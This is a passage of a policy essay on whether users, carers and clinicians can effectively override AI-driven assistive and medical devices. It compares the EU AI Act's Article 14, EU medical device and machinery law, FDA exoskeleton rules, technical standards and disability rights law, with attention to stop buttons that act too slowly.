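Overrides hidden from the user are especially hard to defend. If a carer slows a wheelchair from a phone without telling the user, the user may think the motor is failing or that they are driving badly. The chair should show who has changed its behaviour and keep a record that the user, or someone they trust, can read.

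Some help is hard to classify. Eve's trained companion protects the user from falls, but the user can't walk anywhere the companion won't go.

### Remote locks and updates

A manufacturer may hold an override through remote software updates. These can fix a dangerous fault overnight, without thousands of people having to visit a clinic, but they can also change a device's behavior while its user is asleep. For example, an update that makes a feeding arm approach 20% faster could leave a user unable to stop it in time, even if the new speed is safe for most people.

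Users should therefore be able to choose when to install an update and return to the old version if the new one doesn't suit them. But if the software has a serious defect, such as sometimes making a wheelchair accelerate by itself, the manufacturer may reasonably disable the faulty function without waiting for consent. It should leave manual driving available if that is safe, and it should never lock a chair that is moving or on a road. This exception does not cover locking a chair because its owner has missed a payment, since that does not protect the person using it.

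A remote override can also let strangers control the device. In 2021, Medtronic expanded a recall of remote controls for some older insulin pumps because someone nearby could record and replay the radio signal to deliver extra insulin or stop delivery. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises the same concern about brain stimulators. A device should accept routine remote changes only after someone confirms them on the device itself, which an attacker at a distance can't do. Emergency changes can't always wait for confirmation, so they should only be able to make the device do less.

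### When two people disagree

Kellmeyer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that criteria for when people should override medical devices, and when devices should override people, "remain to be developed". The same problem arises when two people can both override a device. A simple ranking, such as doctor over carer over patient, would give the patient the least say about their own body.

It is better to rank the commands before the people giving them. A stop should normally override a command to continue, because a needless stop usually wastes time, while a needless movement can cause an injury. If both people want the device to move but in different directions, the person it acts on should usually prevail. Someone present should take priority over someone far away, because the person present can see more and can help if something goes wrong.

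| Conflict | Whose command should prevail | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| The user says stop, the carer says continue | The user's | Stopping there is more dangerous |
| The carer says stop, the user says continue | The carer's, briefly | There is no immediate danger |
| A nurse stops a surgical robot, the surgeon wants to continue | The nurse's, until the surgeon has checked | A pause would let the patient bleed |
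| The patient wants an implant off, the doctor wants it on | The patient's, by a medically safe method | The patient can't make the decision |
| The manufacturer wants to change a device, the user refuses | The user's | A serious defect |

Letting either of two people stop a device catches more errors than relying on one. If each independently notices 80% of dangerous movements, together they catch 96%. But if each also needlessly stops 2% of a robotic arm's 300 daily movements, needless stops rise from six a day to about twelve. Two people are also unlikely to be independent, because each may relax, believing the other is watching. A surgical team can avoid this by naming one person to watch the robot.

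The rule that a stop prevails lets a carer keep a device stopped indefinitely. If the carer never agrees that the danger has passed, the stop becomes restraint. A wheelchair could return control to its user at very low speed after a minute unless the carer gives a reason that the chair records. For a longer dispute, the user needs to be able to call someone who doesn't work for the carer.

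## What laws and standards require

Several of the main rules for assistive and medical devices require a stop control or a safe fallback, and a few use words such as "effectively" that could be read as requiring a user's override to work in time. None sets a general deadline for the override to take effect. Manufacturers must obey statutes and regulations, but they don't have to follow a regulator's guidance or a technical standard if they show by other means that their device is safe. In practice most follow the standards, because regulators accept conformity with them as evidence of safety.

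### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is the closest thing in binding law to a duty to provide an override. It covers only "high-risk" systems. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

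The article covers noticing problems better than most rules do. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Together these duties cover most of what makes an override effective, but they don't address how quickly it must work. A stop button that takes effect half a second after the injury would still meet the article's wording on stop buttons.

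A reader commenting on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, argues that the provisions on overriding and stopping assume there is time to intervene. The reader adds that most current software can show that somebody pressed override, but not whether the action was still reversible when they did. A forum comment has no legal authority, but the point is correct, and it applies even more to a robot arm than to the office software the reader seems to have in mind.

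Two qualifications weaken the duty further. A manufacturer has to build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and can leave other measures to the organisation that uses the system. Overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The maker of a prosthetic leg could argue that a button that cuts the power mid-step is not appropriate, and would usually be right, since the user might fall. But a maker could also cite the same phrase to leave out an override simply because it is expensive.

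It is also unclear whether the person wearing the device is its overseer. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to supply the system to a "deployer" in a way that lets the assigned people oversee it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A rehabilitation centre that owns an exoskeleton is a deployer and can make a therapist the overseer. A man who wears his own powered leg in daily life is probably not a deployer, so it is unclear who must have the abilities that Article 14 lists. The general duty of effective oversight still applies, and the sensible reading is that he must be able to oversee the leg himself.

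### Which devices it covers, and from when

According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body (for medical devices, a notified body). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance, concludes that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk.

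Implants and closed-loop insulin systems must be assessed by a notified body, so if they use AI, they should fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight. An ordinary powered wheelchair generally doesn't need this assessment, because it belongs to the lowest risk class and its manufacturer certifies it. A smart wheelchair in that class could therefore steer its user around a hospital without being a high-risk AI system, even though it could drive down a staircase.

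The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its introductory text, AI whose only purpose is user assistance, convenience or automation does not perform a safety function. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A classifier that can mistake stairs for level ground is therefore a safety component, even though a manufacturer might describe it, like nearly everything in this field, as user assistance.

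Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Adding an override therefore would not remove a system from the high-risk category.

Article 14 doesn't yet bind any medical device. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. Models already on sale by then get an exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

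This exemption could discourage manufacturers from improving override controls. Suppose an exoskeleton goes on sale in 2027 with a stop button that its wearer can't reach in time. If the manufacturer later redesigns the controls to fix this, the redesign might count as a significant change, and the whole device would then have to comply. Leaving the button as it is would be cheaper. The Commission could remove that incentive by confirming that a better override doesn't end the exemption.

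### Changes that could remove the duty before it starts

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The amended AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by the laws in Section B, most of these requirements apply only if the EU writes them into the product's own law.

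In 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act and kept medical devices in Section A. According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the European Parliament had wanted to fold the AI requirements into each sector's laws, but the member states wanted the two sets of requirements to apply in parallel, and their position prevailed. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, is now seeking the change Parliament wanted through the revision of the medical device rules.

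That revision would also move medical devices to Section B, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Article 14 would then apply to them only if a further Commission act required it. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal. Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

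By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI Act requirements, including Article 14, because the law specific to a product already protects people equally well. It is not clear that medical device law gives equal protection when someone needs to stop or override a device.

The change to the machinery rules affects assistive robots that aren't medical devices, such as one that fetches a drink from the kitchen. The European Commission must add AI requirements to those rules by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Whether a robot's owner gets a usable override will depend on how the Commission words the new requirements.

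### Medical device and machinery law

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which now applies, has no general requirement that devices include a stop button or an override. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must try safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training. Manufacturers must also take appropriate steps in advance to limit the consequences of a single fault in an electronic system.

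This order helps users who can't react quickly. If a manufacturer could have made a feeding arm slow down near the face, it can't satisfy the regulation by writing "press stop if the arm moves unexpectedly" in the manual, because safe design ranks above instructions. However, the regulation addresses risks, and a device that safely does something its user doesn't want may pose none. It would be hard, for example, to fault a robot under the regulation because it keeps offering soup to a woman who has had enough.

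Machinery law fills part of the gap. Article 1(12) of the Medical Device Regulation requires a medical device that is also a machine to meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than the Regulation's own. This covers most powered wheelchairs, arms and exoskeletons. The machinery requirements currently come from the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace in January 2027.

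The EU Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) and its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, both require a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, and the stop command must take priority over the start command. Both also require an emergency stop that is quick to reach and halts the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. The newer regulation adds that if a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

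However, a machine doesn't need an emergency stop if the stop would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. This makes sense for a machine that already stops as fast as it can, but it also gives manufacturers a stronger case for omitting the stop from devices that do harm faster.

### The United States

The FDA regulates powered leg exoskeletons under 21 CFR 890.3480, which includes "special controls", or binding requirements for one type of device. Manufacturers must analyse software hazards, test the device's commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, and run clinical tests that record adverse events. They must also verify and validate manual override controls "if present", which is the rule's only direct reference to overriding.

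The rule doesn't require an exoskeleton to have an override, but if it has one, the override must work. The rule also doesn't set a response time or specify whether the wearer, a companion or a therapist should hold the controls.

Training is the strongest part of the special controls, because afterwards the clinician, user and companion must all be able to use every safety feature. The FDA's October 2025 clearance summary for the Atalante X, a self-balancing exoskeleton for rehabilitation centres, describes one example. Trainee operators practise in pairs and take turns as the patient, so each learns what it is like to depend on someone else's reactions.

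The same summary shows that the US system required Wandercraft to demonstrate that the new version was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. Both versions of the Atalante X rely on outside support if something fails, and the FDA accepted this. The published tests cover electrical safety, software and durability, among other things, but the summary gives no stopping time. If the earlier devices had no override that the wearer could use, this kind of comparison puts little pressure on a manufacturer to add one.

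The clinical studies included 51 patients in total and reported no serious adverse events, which is reassuring but compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The special controls don't require manufacturers to record how often someone tried to stop the device or whether it stopped in time, and the summary doesn't report either.

In 2023, the FDA published nonbinding guidance on closed-loop medical devices, which respond to a measurement from the patient's body, such as blood pressure. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* recommends fallback modes for when the loop can't continue safely, for instance because a sensor has failed. It also warns designers that people who supervise automation can become complacent or lose track of what it is doing.

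A fallback mode is a protective function that responds to detected faults, so it can't replace an override. If a brain stimulator works as designed but makes the patient feel like someone else, there is no fault to detect, and only a control that the patient or a clinician can use would help.

### Voluntary standards

Technical standards are more detailed than the laws. The table lists the general standard for electrical medical equipment first, because the more specific medical standards build on it.

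| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 (2005, amended 2020) | Nearly all electrical medical equipment | Any emergency stop must work with one action and be quick enough to rely on |
| IEC 60601-1-10 (2007, amended 2020) | Controllers that adjust treatment to the patient's body | A fallback mode |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) | Surgical robots | The general rule, plus requirements specific to surgery |
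| IEC 80601-2-78 (2019, amended 2024) | Rehabilitation robots, including medical exoskeletons | The general rule, plus requirements specific to these robots |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Stop functions, and limits on the harm from wrong autonomous decisions |
| ISO 7176-14 (2022) | Controls of powered wheelchairs and scooters | Usable controls, and safe behaviour when a part or signal fails |

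The clause on emergency stops in IEC 60601-1 comes closest to the idea of a time budget. If a manufacturer considers an emergency stop necessary, the operator must be close enough, and able to respond quickly enough, for the stop to be relied on to prevent harm. Using the stop must not create a new mechanical hazard. To apply this clause properly, a manufacturer would have to find out how quickly the actual operator reacts, and a button at the therapist's end of the room might not meet the requirement.

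The clause applies only when the manufacturer judges that a stop is necessary. A manufacturer can decide that it isn't and control the risk in another way. The clause therefore prevents a slow stop from counting as protection, but it doesn't guarantee that a device will have a fast one. It also refers to an "operator", who in a clinic is often the therapist.

ISO 13482 instead requires designers to ensure that a wrong autonomous decision doesn't create an unacceptable risk, whether or not anyone intervenes. This requirement is more useful for fast devices. ISO has been working on a replacement with a wider scope, since the 2014 edition predates most of the learned controllers now in use.

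The wheelchair standard was written for chairs that follow a joystick, and it suits them well. It covers how much force the controls need, which matters to someone with weak hands, and what happens if the joystick signal fails. It gives less guidance on what should happen when the joystick works but the software overrides it. Powered prosthetic legs are also poorly covered, because IEC 80601-2-78 excludes artificial limbs and the older standard that applies to them deals largely with strength and construction.

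### Whether human rights law supports an override

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system. According to Lennon's *Mind over machine*, the recommendation is non-binding and aims, among other things, for individuals to retain control over their mind and body. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO official, told UN News that people need to know they can stop using the devices "if they wish."

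That is a right to give up the device, which is much weaker than a right to override it. A woman who can switch off her brain-controlled arm for good but can't cancel an individual movement has to choose between accepting its mistakes and going without it. The broader aim of retaining control over one's body would support a veto, but a government could adopt the recommendation without requiring manufacturers to provide one.

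The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds the states that have ratified it. The EU is a party, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Article 3 includes "the freedom to make one's own choices" among its principles, and Article 17 protects physical and mental integrity on an equal basis with others. Article 20 is the most relevant, because it commits states to facilitating the personal mobility of people with disabilities "in the manner and at the time of their choice".

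A wheelchair that takes its user somewhere she has told it not to go is hard to reconcile with that phrase, so the convention gives good support to a right to override in general. But its duties fall on governments, so she couldn't simply use it to sue the manufacturer. The words "on an equal basis with others" also weaken the case for a right to override devices that act as fast as reflexes, because people without disabilities can't veto their own reflexes either.

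Evidence from users could make these broad principles easier to apply. Ienca, Valle and Raspopovic (2025) argue in *Clinical trials for implantable neural prostheses* that trials should assess whether an implant changes its user's sense of agency and whether its outputs match what the user intended. They cite a review in which only one of 73 studies involved a user of an implanted device. If regulators adopted the proposal, trial results would at least show whether an implant regularly acted against its user's intentions.

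### A device that acts within 100 milliseconds

Suppose a company sells balance-assisting boots as a medical device. The boots finish their push 100 ms after they detect a fall, but their learned classifier sometimes mistakes the lurch of a bus for a fall. The company fits a red stop button at the wearer's waist. Even a wearer who matched the fastest average reaction in Helander and colleagues' robot-arm pilot, 250 ms, would press the button 150 ms after the push had ended.

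| Rule | Legal force | Is the late button enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but for medical devices only from August 2028 | It fits the wording on stop buttons, but probably isn't "effective" oversight |
| Medical Device Regulation | Law | No button required, and one can't replace a safer design |
| Machinery rules | Law, where more specific | It may qualify for the exception, so the company might not need an emergency stop |
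| US special controls | Law | Yes, if the company has tested it, but it could also leave it out |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Advice | Concerned with fallback, and may not cover boots that sense only movement |
| IEC 60601-1 | Voluntary | No, it can't count as protection against the push |
| UN disability convention | Binds states | No technical test |

Only the general medical standard clearly rejects the stop button as protection against the push, and that standard is voluntary. Article 14 could also rule it out if regulators and courts treat the word "effectively" as a separate requirement. They should, because otherwise the word adds nothing to the list of controls that follows it. But an enforcement authority that checked the list item by item would find a stop button and a safe state, and might not check anything else.

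The AI Act is, oddly, stricter about reversibility during a six-month real-world test than during the years of use that follow. Companies can test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to AI in regulated products. One condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Nobody can reverse a push that has already moved someone's ankle, so on a literal reading the company could not test the boots this way. It could still run an ordinary clinical investigation under medical device law.

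A law requiring every device to have a timely override would ban the boots, which would be a mistake if they prevent more falls than they cause. The better legal response is to stop counting the button as a safeguard against a push it can't stop in time. The company would then have to show that the push is weak enough to be harmless on a bus, or that the classifier's errors are rare enough for the benefit to outweigh them. The Medical Device Regulation's order of measures already supports this approach.

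The result should be different for a feeding arm that lunges 10 cm in 100 ms, because feeding does not require that speed. Under the same order of measures, the manufacturer should slow the arm enough for its user to stop it, and a regulator could insist on this without any new law. The regulator would first have to ask for the user's reaction time, which no rule in the table requires the manufacturer to measure.

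The standards meant to spell out Article 14 were among the causes of the delay to 2028, so there is still time to add that measurement to them. They could require manufacturers to measure how long the intended users take to stop the device under realistic conditions, and to publish the slow times along with the average. A manufacturer could then claim the stop as a safeguard only against harm that takes longer to occur than those slow times.
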